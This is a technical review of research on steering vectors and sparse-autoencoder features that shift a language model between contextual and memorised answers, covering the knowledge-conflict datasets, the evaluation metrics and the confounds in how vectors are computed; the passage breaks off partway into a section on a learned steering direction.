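# Steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features that switch a language model between answers from its prompt and answers from memory

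## How a language model can answer from its prompt or from memory

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its answer to a factual question can come from its weights, the numbers set during training, which store many facts about the world, or from its prompt, the text that a user or program supplies along with the question. The two sources usually agree. When they don't, researchers can shift which one the model uses by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. Some add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. Others strengthen or weaken a few features, which are patterns that a sparse autoencoder has learned to find in the model's computed numbers.

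In an example from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024), a model is told in its prompt that the capital of France is London and is then asked for the capital of France. "London" is the contextual answer, which the text in the prompt states or implies. "Paris" is the parametric answer, or answer from memory, which the model gives from its weights when the prompt contains only the question. When the two differ, the case is called a knowledge conflict, a problem that *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) first set out formally. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also applies the term to contradictions among several passages in one prompt, and to cases where a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Work on steering the source of an answer mostly concerns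 conflicts between context and memory.

Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models have to be open because experimenters need to read and overwrite their internal numbers, which commercial interfaces don't allow. For instance, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiments in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and put larger models in an appendix. The largest language models now have trillions of parameters (Subramani, 2026, *Harnessing the Latent Space*), so results from small models may not carry over to them.

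### When each source is wanted

Many applications depend on a model answering from its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use facts newer than its training data. This fails if the model answers from its weights instead. But relying on the prompt does harm when a retrieved page is wrong or irrelevant, or when a user plants text meant to override the model's built-in behaviour.

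A user may need answers from both the prompt and the model's memory when discussing a single document. Minder and colleagues describe a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the article. The user then asks what critics might say against it, and the model should now draw on what it learned elsewhere, however confidently the article is written. A fixed preference for either source would suit only one of these questions, so it is useful to have a control that can shift the model toward either one.

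Any control over whether a model answers from its prompt or from memory acts on an existing tendency, which varies with the model and the question. Longpre and colleagues altered passages to contradict facts the model had seen in training. Their question-answering model still gave the old answer up to 20 percent of the time after training on one dataset and up to 75 percent after training on another. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed that models rely more on memory for people and places that appeared often in training, and found a relationship of that kind. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that, when prompts invoked the trained answer as well as the conflicting text, a Llama model followed the context in 85 percent of cases for the least established facts and 54 percent for the best established.

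### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of this size. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt.

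The vector that the model keeps for each token, and that every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. Lou and colleagues write one layer's work in two steps:

$$\tilde h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_{1:i}^{\,l}), \qquad h_i^{\,l+1} = \tilde h_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\tilde h_i^{\,l})$$

Here $h_i^{\,l}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention step, Attn, gathers information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP step is a small network that works on each token separately. The layer adds both results to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Any information that favors "Paris" or "London" as the first word of the answer must therefore reach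 the final token's residual stream by the end of the last layer, and many of the edits act at that token.

The usual explanation for why adding a vector there can change the source of an answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. If $u$ is a vector of length one along such a direction, the dot product $u \cdot h$ is the coordinate of the activation $h$, which measures how far $h$ lies along that direction. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. The word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" land near "queen", and simple linear classifiers have read grammar, place and time from activations, but a model's record of the board during a game appears to be highly non-linear. The survey finds much better support for the weak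 form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, than for the strong form, that all are.

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that some concepts are represented as directions in a model's activations. Steering needs only this form, provided that the choice between prompt and memory is one of those concepts. Minder and colleagues reported that it is, and that one learned direction in one layer is enough to control the choice. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines whether the unedited model relies on such a direction.

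### Adding a vector to the residual stream

The basic edit is one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The model continues its computation from $h'$ in place of $h$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the unsteered model. Lou and colleagues build $v$ to point from contextual answers toward parametric ones, so a positive $\alpha$ steers toward memory and a negative $\alpha$ steers toward context. With $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$, the coordinate along the vector changes from $u \cdot h$ to $u \cdot h + \alpha\lVert v\rVert$, and the components perpendicular to $v$ do not change at that layer. The shift is the same size for every prompt, regardless of how close the model already was to switching.

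Steering vectors began as a way to make a model produce one exact sentence. Subramani traces the idea to work in 2019 on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before today's transformers. The name arrived with Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, who used a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They froze its weights and searched by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that made a target sentence $x$ as probable as possible:

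$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

Adding the result at layer 6 or 7 of the model's 12 recovered the sentences almost perfectly, scoring 99 or more out of 100 for overlap with the target. The same procedure scored 34 at the input embedding and 7 just before the output.

Subtracting the average vector for 100 negative restaurant reviews from the average for 100 positive ones gave a vector that could flip the tone of new sentences. At twice its normal size, the vector toward negative sentiment turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is unpleasant." At one and a half times, the output degenerated into repetitions of "bitter". The method has continued to have problems with fluency at high strength.

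In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues compute a steering vector without a search. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the love-minus-hate vector cut toxic output by 17 percent and slightly reduced fluency and relevance. *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, set out a broader programme of reading concepts from activations and controlling the model through them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky and colleagues average the difference over hundreds of contrasting pairs, which removes much of the noise that comes from any one pair, and add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Most later vectors for choosing between context and memory are based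 on this averaged version.

### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector is dense, meaning that nearly all its entries are non-zero, and it can represent concepts its maker did not intend to include. Suppose the prompts a model answers from memory ask for dates more often than the prompts it answers from context. The difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of prompts will then partly represent "the answer is a date", along with whatever controls which source the model uses. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If so, the directions that represent these concepts must overlap, and steering along one also affects others.

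A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that tries to pull such a mixture apart. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, give it in two equations, one to encode and one to decode:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_\theta(h - b) + b_\theta\big), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i + b$$

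The first equation turns an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers into a list $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ keeps negative values out of $z$, and training pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$, which is close to $h$ but not equal to it. Each $f_i$ is a vector in the dictionary, $z_i$ is its strength on this input, and together they make up one SAE feature. Training sets the matrices $W_\theta$ and $W_\phi$ (whose columns are the $f_i$) and the offsets $b$ and $b_\theta$.

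Raising the strength of feature $i$ by an amount $\delta$ adds $\delta f_i$ to the rebuilt activation, so editing a feature still means adding a vector. If each feature stands for one recognisable thing, an experimenter can build that vector from the features that go with the source of the answer and leave out unrelated ones, such as a feature for dates. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for their method, SpARE, which edits a small set of features in a few layers. SpARE depends on the dictionary having features that correspond to the choice of source, which SAE training does not guarantee.

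### The test sets

Three collections of artificial conflicts between prompt and memory recur in this work. One of them, NQ-Swap, pairs real Google search questions with Wikipedia passages that answer them, then replaces the answer in each passage with a different one. The version that *CoCoA* (2025) describes has 4,000 items. It uses a method from Longpre and colleagues, who find answers that are names, dates or numbers and replace every mention in the passage. In their running example, they change "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. By default, they pick the replacement at random from other answers of the same type. In a sample they checked by hand, 84 percent of the replacements read fluently, compared with 98 percent of the originals.

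The types are broad, though, and some substituted answers are absurd. One NQ-Swap item that Lou and colleagues reprint gives Kentucky as the country that borders both Belarus and Romania. A model might not repeat such an answer because the passage makes no sense, rather than because the model tends to answer from memory.

MacNoise addresses that weakness. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked a sample of entity-swapped passages and found that in 27.5 percent the new entity clashed with the rest of the passage, as when a founder gets a new name but his wife keeps the old surname. To make MacNoise, they had GPT-4 rewrite the test set passages so that they no longer supported the true answer, and they found no such clashes in a sample of the rewrites. The rewrites also mislead models more. With 35 percent of the retrieved documents altered, GPT-3.5's share of right answers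 fell from 50.4 to 22.7 percent under entity swaps and to 16.0 percent under MacNoise. But the rewriting can still leave the true answer in the prompt. In the MacNoise prompt that Lou and colleagues print, the passage credits the first Nobel Prize in physics to a "Cindy Bond" but is still titled "Wilhelm Röntgen", so a model could copy from the prompt the answer it is supposed to recall from memory.

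*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) introduces Fakepedia, a dataset built from facts instead of passages. The researchers kept 5,327 facts that GPT2-XL could complete correctly, paired each with up to four false alternatives to which the model assigned low probability, and had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph around each false version. One paragraph describes iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. After filtering, 6,090 paragraphs remained, and annotators judged 97 percent of a sample to be sound. A harder variant never states the false fact directly. In one example, Yahoo makes the Wii U's system software and the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer, so the model has to infer that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano.

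Monea and colleagues asked models to choose between the true and the false answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. With no instruction about which source to use, Mistral-7B picked the contextual answer 90 percent of the time, while Llama2-7B and GPT-4 Turbo each picked it 1 percent of the time. An instruction to rely only on the context raised Llama2-7B to 22 percent and GPT-4 Turbo to 28 percent.

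### Exact match and source-match rate

Exact match counts a free-form answer as correct only if it is the same string as the reference answer, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters. For each method, Zhao and colleagues report exact match against the contextual answer when steering toward context, and against the parametric answer when steering toward memory. Because "The capital is Paris" would not match "Paris", they put three worked examples in the prompt to set the answer format. The passages in those examples agree with the model's memory, so they don't show the model which source to prefer.

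Lou and colleagues use a looser measure, the source-match rate. They search the first 256 tokens of the output for both answers and give it one of four labels: parametric only, contextual only, both, or neither. The rate for a source is the number of outputs with that source's answer alone, divided by all $N$ test items:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{par}} = \frac{N_{\text{parametric-only}}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ctx}} = \frac{N_{\text{contextual-only}}}{N}$$

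The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. On NQ-Swap, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the original answer 33.7 percent of the time and the substitute answer 49.4 percent of the time, which leaves about 17 percent of outputs with both answers or neither. Longpre and colleagues exclude such outputs from their memorization ratio, $M_R = p_o/(p_o + p_s)$, which divides the share of original answers by the combined share of original and substitute answers. On the Llama figures, it would be 41 percent instead of 33.7. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same test set.

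String search also mislabels some answers. One steered output in Lou and colleagues' examples credits the song "White Wedding" to Billy Idol and adds that the context mentions Dido. String search labels this output "both", though most readers would say the model had answered from memory. The researchers also had a second language model label 100 outputs from each of four datasets without seeing the string-search labels. The totals were close. On MacNoise, string search labeled 77 percent of outputs as giving only the correct answer, and the second model labeled 74 percent that way. The largest gap on MacNoise was in the "both" category, at 1 percent for string search and 8 percent for the second model. The researchers compared only totals, which can be close even when the two methods label individual outputs differently.

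## Computing a steering vector from contrasting prompts

Computing a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another cancels what the sets share and keeps every difference between them, including differences the researchers did not intend. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored users' preferences as vectors and added them back in later conversations. The model recalled a stored dislike as a like unless the vector was computed by subtracting the opposite preference. Without that subtraction, the vector kept the subject of the preference but lost whether the user liked or disliked it.

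Vectors for choosing between context and memory have the same problem. Researchers have computed them from at least four different contrasts, and each contrast varies something else along with the source of the answer.

### A difference in means by hand

Suppose a model's residual stream had three numbers per token instead of thousands, each with a known meaning. The first rises when the model is about to answer from memory, the second rises when the prompt contains a passage, and the third depends on the topic of the question. The numbers in this example are invented, and the entries of a real activation don't come with known meanings.

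The model receives each of two questions, about the capitals of France and Japan, once alone and once after a passage that gives a false answer.

| Question (invented numbers) | Question alone | Question with false passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | (3, 0, 5) | (1, 5, 6) | (2, −5, −1) |
| Capital of Japan | (5, 0, 1) | (1, 7, 0) | (4, −7, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 0, 3) | (1, 6, 3) | (3, −6, 0) |

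The steering vector is the last entry, $v = (3, -6, 0)$. Averaging over the two questions removed the effect of the topic, which was −1 for one question and +1 for the other. The effect of the passage remains, because every prompt in one set has a passage and no prompt in the other set does. Adding more questions would not remove it, because averaging only removes differences that vary from pair to pair.

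Adding $v$ at a strength of 1 to the France prompt with the false passage gives $(1, 5, 6) + (3, -6, 0) = (4, -1, 6)$. The number for answering from memory rises from 1 to 4, as intended, but the number for the passage falls from 5 to −1, which is lower than for either question alone. If the model now answers "Paris", it may have switched to its memory while still representing the passage, or it may be computing as if there were no passage to use.

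### The question alone against the question with a passage

For example, Lou and colleagues contrast the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with one that puts a false statement about the capital before the same question. In the test sets, the two prompts differ much more in length. One NQ-Swap question is about the number of episodes in the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*. The conflict prompt puts an encyclopedia passage before the question, in which the season has 775 episodes.

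To compute the vector, the researchers keep only questions that pass two checks. The model has to answer correctly when it sees the question alone and when it sees four paraphrases, so it reliably knows the fact. It also has to give the false answer when the passage is present. Every remaining pair then has one clear answer from memory and one clear answer from context. They average the activations at the last token of each kind of prompt, in a single layer $\ell$, and subtract:

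$$v^{\ell} = \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{question alone}} - \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{with false passage}}$$

They pick the layer where the two averages differ most in direction. They use 70 percent of NQ-Swap to compute the vector, 15 percent to choose the steering strength and 15 percent for testing.

The second check cannot apply to the test items. If it did, the unsteered model would give the contextual answer to all of them, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does so for only 49.4 percent. According to the paper's appendices, the model only has to answer each test question correctly without the passage. The results therefore cover questions that the model can answer from memory, whether or not the passage normally misleads it. They do not show what steering toward memory does when the model doesn't know the fact.

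Steering raised the rate of the wanted answer in all four models and in both directions. These are the source-match rates on NQ-Swap, in percent:

| Model | Answers from memory, unsteered | Steered toward memory | Answers from context, unsteered | Steered toward context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
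| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Steering toward memory adds 48 percentage points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. Steering toward context adds 19 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama. On MacNoise, the gains range from 4 to 31 points toward memory and from 5.5 to 15 points toward context. A control vector from a random split of the data barely changed Llama's results on NQ-Swap, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the gains. Over ten tries, the control averaged 32.2 percent toward memory and 49.2 percent toward context.

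The vector also falls well short of complete control. When it steers Llama toward context, 44.5 percent of outputs still fail to give only the contextual answer. It is also not the best method on every model. In the same comparison, SpARE reaches 58.7 percent when steering Llama toward memory, though it adds only 2.7 points on Qwen.

### Whether the vector encodes the conflict or the passage

As the invented example suggests, a vector from this contrast could work mainly by encoding whether the prompt contains a passage. Lou and colleagues tested this with two more vectors. Like the original, both start from the question alone, but one subtracts prompts with the true passage, which agrees with the model's memory, and the other subtracts prompts with an irrelevant passage, taken from the next row of NQ-Swap. In the France example, the original vector's passage would give London as the capital,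 the true passage would give Paris, and the irrelevant passage would describe something unrelated to France.

If the original vector encoded only the presence of a passage, all three should steer equally well. The researchers compared them on MacNoise and three other datasets. ParaConflict has synthetic passages with false claims, such as the wrong sport for an athlete. CounterFact has short factual statements in which one item is false. MemoTrap asks the model to end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word, so the "contextual answer" there is the word that the instruction requires. The figures are the percentage of outputs that gave the wanted answer:

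| Dataset and direction | Unsteered | False-passage vector | True-passage vector | Irrelevant-passage vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, toward memory | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| MacNoise, toward memory | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| MemoTrap, toward memory | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CounterFact, toward memory | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| ParaConflict, toward context | 81.7 | 96.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
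| MacNoise, toward context | 27.4 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| MemoTrap, toward context | 29.7 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact, toward context | 60.8 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

The percentages themselves are hard to interpret, because another table in the paper gives 60.0 percent for Llama on MacNoise, from the same unsteered rate of 46.2 percent. Comparing the columns is more useful. The false-passage vector performs best in every row, so the conflict adds something beyond the presence of text.

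The control vectors' share of the gain depends on the direction of steering. Toward memory, the irrelevant-passage vector produces between 48 and 82 percent of the gain from the false-passage vector, even though none of the prompts used to compute it contained a conflict. On ParaConflict, a vector that encodes little more than "there is no passage here" produces most of the effect. Toward context, the two control vectors do much less on ParaConflict and MacNoise, and on CounterFact they make the model answer from context less often than it does without steering. On MemoTrap, however, they still produce about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain. A plausible reason is that a model can answer from memory by ignoring the passage, but has to accept the passage's claims to answer from context.

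The vectors' directions also suggest that the false-passage vector has much in common with the two control vectors, which involve no conflict. Its cosine similarity is 0.899 with the true-passage vector and 0.879 with the irrelevant-passage vector, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so about 81 percent of the false-passage vector's squared length lies along the true-passage vector and 77 percent along the irrelevant-passage vector.

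The invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the average activation with a true passage is $(4, 6, 3)$, with the memory number as high as for the question alone. The true-passage vector is then $(4, 0, 3) - (4, 6, 3) = (0, -6, 0)$, which contains no information about the source of the answer. It still points in nearly the same direction as $(3, -6, 0)$, which does contain that information, with a cosine of $6/\sqrt{45}$, or 0.894.

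Subtracting the false-passage average from the true-passage average would remove the shared part. In the example, this gives $(4, 6, 3) - (1, 6, 3) = (3, 0, 0)$. Lou and colleagues define such a vector in an appendix, but they report a comparison of only the three vectors that start from the question alone. The vector's meaning would still be somewhat uncertain. When a passage agrees with memory, the model gives the same answer whichever source it uses, so the vector might represent "the passage is true" or "the sources agree" instead of "answer from memory".

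Together, the controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the vector encodes only whether context is present. They don't show whether the vector changes the model's choice between prompt and memory or its sensitivity to context in general. Much of the effect seems to come from general sensitivity, especially when the vector steers the model toward memory.

### Adding an instruction to the passage

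ContextFocus is a similar vector that points the other way, toward context. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, also start from the question alone, but the prompt they compare it with has an instruction as well as a passage. For the France example, the model would read that it must answer from the provided context, then the false passage, then the question. Writing $s$ for the instruction, $c$ for the passage and $q$ for the question, the vector for one example is

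$$v = h(s, c, q) - h(q)$$

with both activations read at the last token of the prompt. The researchers average this over 1,501 examples from NQ-Swap. For each example they pick one of 20 wordings of the instruction at random, so that the vector does not depend on one particular phrase.

The contrast can also be split into two vectors. The passage vector, $h(c, q) - h(q)$, comes from adding only the passage. The instruction vector, $h(s, c, q) - h(c, q)$, comes from adding the instruction to a prompt that already has the passage. On NQ-Swap, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the contextual answer 55.5 percent of the time and the answer from memory 22.8 percent of the time. The passage vector changed these rates to 67.0 and 11.4 percent, the instruction vector to 64.0 and 18.1 percent, and the full vector to 75.4 and 8.0 percent.

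Both prompts used to compute the instruction vector contain the same passage, so the presence of a passage cancels out. The vector still adds 8.5 points, so a vector can steer the model toward context without encoding that a passage is present, though this one may partly encode that an instruction is present.

Anand and colleagues conclude that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly works best. But the full vector is exactly the sum of the other two, since the $h(c, q)$ terms cancel when they are added. Unless the two parts point in largely opposite directions, their sum is longer than either, so it moves the activation further at the same steering strength. The separate gains of 11.5 and 8.5 points also add up to almost exactly the joint gain of 19.9. The result is at least as consistent with two similar effects adding together as with a special benefit from combining them.

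The same researchers also tried a more controlled contrast, based on contrastive activation addition. The two prompts share a passage, a question and two answer options, one beginning "According to the context" and the other "Notwithstanding the context". The prompts differ only in the final letter, A or B, which selects an option. The option that follows the context is A in half the examples and B in the other half, so the effect of the letters cancels out. This vector raised the rate of contextual answers to 69.5 percent, less than the full ContextFocus vector did. A contrast with fewer unintended differences does not necessarily steer more strongly, and a large effect is not evidence that a vector represents only one thing.

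Lou and colleagues tested ContextFocus, which was built only to steer toward context, on their own NQ-Swap test items. It steered Llama toward context slightly better than their vector did, at 56.8 percent against 55.5, but did worse toward memory, at 44.6 percent against 56.8. On the other three models, it did worse in both directions.

### What the question-alone prompt removes

If the baseline is the question alone, the steering vector includes the effect of the passage itself. But the two prompts end with the same words, so subtracting their last-token activations removes much that is unrelated to the source of the answer, such as the question's topic and the fact that an answer comes next.

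Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much the choice of activations matters by changing only the activations that went into the vector. They steered models to mention a topic such as dogs, adopt a style, refuse requests or write nonsense, rather than to choose between context and memory. Their best method, tail subtraction, takes the activation for a prompt that sets up the target behaviour and subtracts the activation for the final part of that prompt alone. With averaged vectors on Gemma-2-9B, steering succeeded 29 percent of the time when they subtracted nothing, 60 percent when they subtracted ordinary contrasting examples, and 86 percent with tail subtraction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 17, 35 and 55 percent. The contrasts used by Lou and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues are close to tail subtraction, because one prompt contains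 the passage followed by the question and the other contains only the question.

Ye and colleagues also found that activations from just before the model starts its answer make better vectors than activations from a finished answer. Averaged over three models, steering succeeded 48 percent of the time with the last token of the prompt and 20 percent with an average over the answer's text. This may be because an activation taken after "London" has appeared represents the word but contains little of the computation that led to it. Most researchers already use the last token of the prompt to compute vectors that control whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory.

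### A relevant sentence against an irrelevant one

Another way to stop the vector from encoding the presence of text is to put a sentence of similar length in both prompts. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) does this and includes the false answer in both sentences, but only one sentence is relevant to the question. For the France question, the relevant sentence would be "According to records, the capital of France is London," and the irrelevant one might be about gardening in London. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the true answer is Antarctica. The relevant sentence places the ridge in "the continent of Dublin", while the irrelevant one is about Dublin's soil and rainy gardening season.

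Their dataset has 7,642 entries covering 27 kinds of fact, such as continents and places of death. Some false answers are of the same type as the true one, as when "Americas" replaces "Antarctica", and others, like "Dublin", are not. A language model wrote the sentences, with a limit of 12 to 16 words. The vector is the average activation with irrelevant sentences (IC) minus the average with relevant ones (RC):

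$$v_{\ell,k} = \mu^{\text{IC}}_{\ell,k} - \mu^{\text{RC}}_{\ell,k}$$

The letter $k$ stands for the position where the activations are read, which can be the subject of the question, the false answer or the last token. The false answer, "London", occurs in both sentences, so reading at that position allows a comparison of the model's activations on the same word when it is a candidate answer and when it is not.

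The vector steered Gemma2-2B in both directions when tested on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. When a question followed a false statement that the model normally copied, a large positive strength raised the true answer from nearly 0 to as much as 66 percent of outputs. A smaller negative strength made the model copy the false answer from a vague, unrelated sentence in up to 34 percent of cases. The effects were weaker in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, at 25 and 15 percent.

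This contrast removes the differences in length and in the presence of text, but other differences remain. The relevant sentence names the subject of the question, France, and the irrelevant one does not, so the vector may partly encode that difference. The irrelevant sentence also makes no claim about the capital of France, so the model has no conflict to resolve and can only answer from memory. The vector therefore encodes the text's relevance to the question at least as directly as it encodes which of two competing answers to use.

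The prompt's instructions strengthen that link. Farahani and colleagues told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge otherwise. Under that rule, judging whether a sentence is relevant is the same as choosing a source. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the boundary they were studying, and that the vector might change with a different prompt.

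### The same prompts sorted by the model's answer

In SpARE, Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of prompt for both groups, a question with a passage that contradicts the model's memory. They run the model and sort the prompts by its answer. For example, a prompt whose passage says that the capital of France is London goes into the context group if the model answers "London" and into the memory group if it answers "Paris". They then use a sparse autoencoder to turn the last-token activations into features and average the features in each group. They weight each example according to the model's confidence in its answer, which helps slightly.

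The prompts in both groups contain a passage and a conflict, so the presence of either can't account for the difference between the averages. This is also the only one of the four contrasts that compares what the model did under a conflict. Its weakness is that the researchers don't choose which questions go in each group. Each prompt produces one answer, so the groups consist largely of different questions, and these are unlikely to be split at random. For example, well-known facts and absurd passages could be more common in the memory group, and both would then affect the averages. Zhao and colleagues note that the averages still contain activity specific to individual examples that has no role in choosing a source. Keeping only the features most closely related to the model's choice helps, but a feature for famous people would still be kept if famous people were more common in the memory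 group.

Sorting examples by outcome can go badly wrong. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a small Llama model on logical reasoning by asking it to label pairs of statements as "entailment" or "contradiction". The model labeled every pair "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. The researchers computed a vector from the average difference between successful and failed cases and added it to the model on the kinds of problem it had been failing. Its accuracy on those problems rose to 100 percent.

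They then added the same vector on problems where the correct label was "entailment", which the model had been getting right 99.6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4 percent because the model now called many of these pairs contradictions. In this task, getting a contradiction right just means writing "contradiction", so the vector had captured a preference for that word rather than an ability to reason. Accuracy fell nearly as far, to 44.2 percent, when they replaced the difference in means with the main direction of variation between the groups.

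The problem should be milder for the choice between context and memory, because no single word marks an answer from memory, which may be "Paris" for one question and a year for the next. A type of answer could still have the effect that the label had here if one group had many more dates than the other. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures by label before averaging. The equivalent for context and memory would be to put equal numbers of people, places and dates in each group.

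### High against low stated authority

The remaining contrast keeps the claim the same but changes how the prompt presents it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* compares "definitely" with "unverified rumor". For the France example, one prompt would state that the capital is definitely London, and the other would present this as an unverified rumor. The experiments mostly use claims about colours, such as that grass is purple. A model follows the confident version more often, so the difference between the two should be related to why it accepts or rejects a claim.

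The researchers don't compute the vector from false claims, however. They use true ones, so that both prompts would name Paris, once with confidence and once as a rumor. With $\mu_{H}$ for the average activation at the end of the high-authority prompts and $\mu_{L}$ for the low-authority ones, the vector in layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell = \mu_{H,\ell} - \mu_{L,\ell}$$

The context and the model's memory agree in every prompt, and the correct answer is the same on both sides of the subtraction. The vector therefore can't simply encode the difference between "London" and "Paris", or between conflict and no conflict. Both prompts contain a claim about the subject of the question, so the presence of relevant text cancels out too. The set of questions is balanced so that no colour appears with high authority more often than another. When the researchers recomputed the vector from ten random halves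 of the subjects, the ten vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.96, so the vector depends little on the particular facts.

The two prompts still differ in tone and slightly in length, so a vector computed from them could represent hedging, or the idea of a rumor, with no direct link to whether the answer comes from the prompt or from memory. The vector also covers only one reason for trusting or distrusting a text, which is how doubtful it sounds. A model that answers from memory because it knows a fact well may do so through some other part of its computation. Dependence on particular words is less of a concern. In both Qwen and Llama, vectors computed from other signs of authority, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a claimed consensus, also made the model more likely to accept claims with signs that weren't used to compute the vector.

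## Learning a single direction that sets the source of the answer

Minder and colleagues learned a direction through training instead of subtracting one average from another. They trained it until they could switch the answer's source between the prompt and memory by copying a single number, the model's activity along that direction, from one run to another. They could then control the source by setting the number themselves.

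### The same passage with opposite instructions

Each of their prompts has a passage, an instruction and a question. In the France example, the passage gives London as the capital, and the instruction tells the model either to consider only the context or to ignore it. The researchers use every passage and question twice, once with each instruction. The two prompts in a pair differ by a few words, so comparing the model's activations on them cancels out the effects of the passage, the topic and the conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

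They score models by pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly:

$$\mathrm{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_i^{\text{use}} = a_i^{\text{ctx}}\big]\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[y_i^{\text{ignore}} = a_i^{\text{mem}}\big]$$

Here $y_i^{\text{use}}$ and $y_i^{\text{ignore}}$ are the model's answers under the two instructions, $a_i^{\text{ctx}}$ and $a_i^{\text{mem}}$ are the contextual answer and the answer from memory, and each bracket equals 1 if the two answers inside it match and 0 if they don't. A model that always follows the passage gets half the prompts right and has a pair accuracy of zero. A model with a pair accuracy of 80 percent must be right at least 80 percent of the time under each instruction.

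Most of the passages come from Fakepedia and cover 23 kinds of fact. One describes a Finnish-born artist, Pasi Rautiainen, whom the Tunisian government has made an honorary citizen, and the model has to complete the sentence "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of". Two other test sets are harder. One uses Fakepedia's two-step passages, where the model has to infer the false answer. The other uses arithmetic questions such as (5 + 1) / 2, with a context stating that 5 = 9. The answer is 3 by ordinary arithmetic and 5 if the model follows the context.

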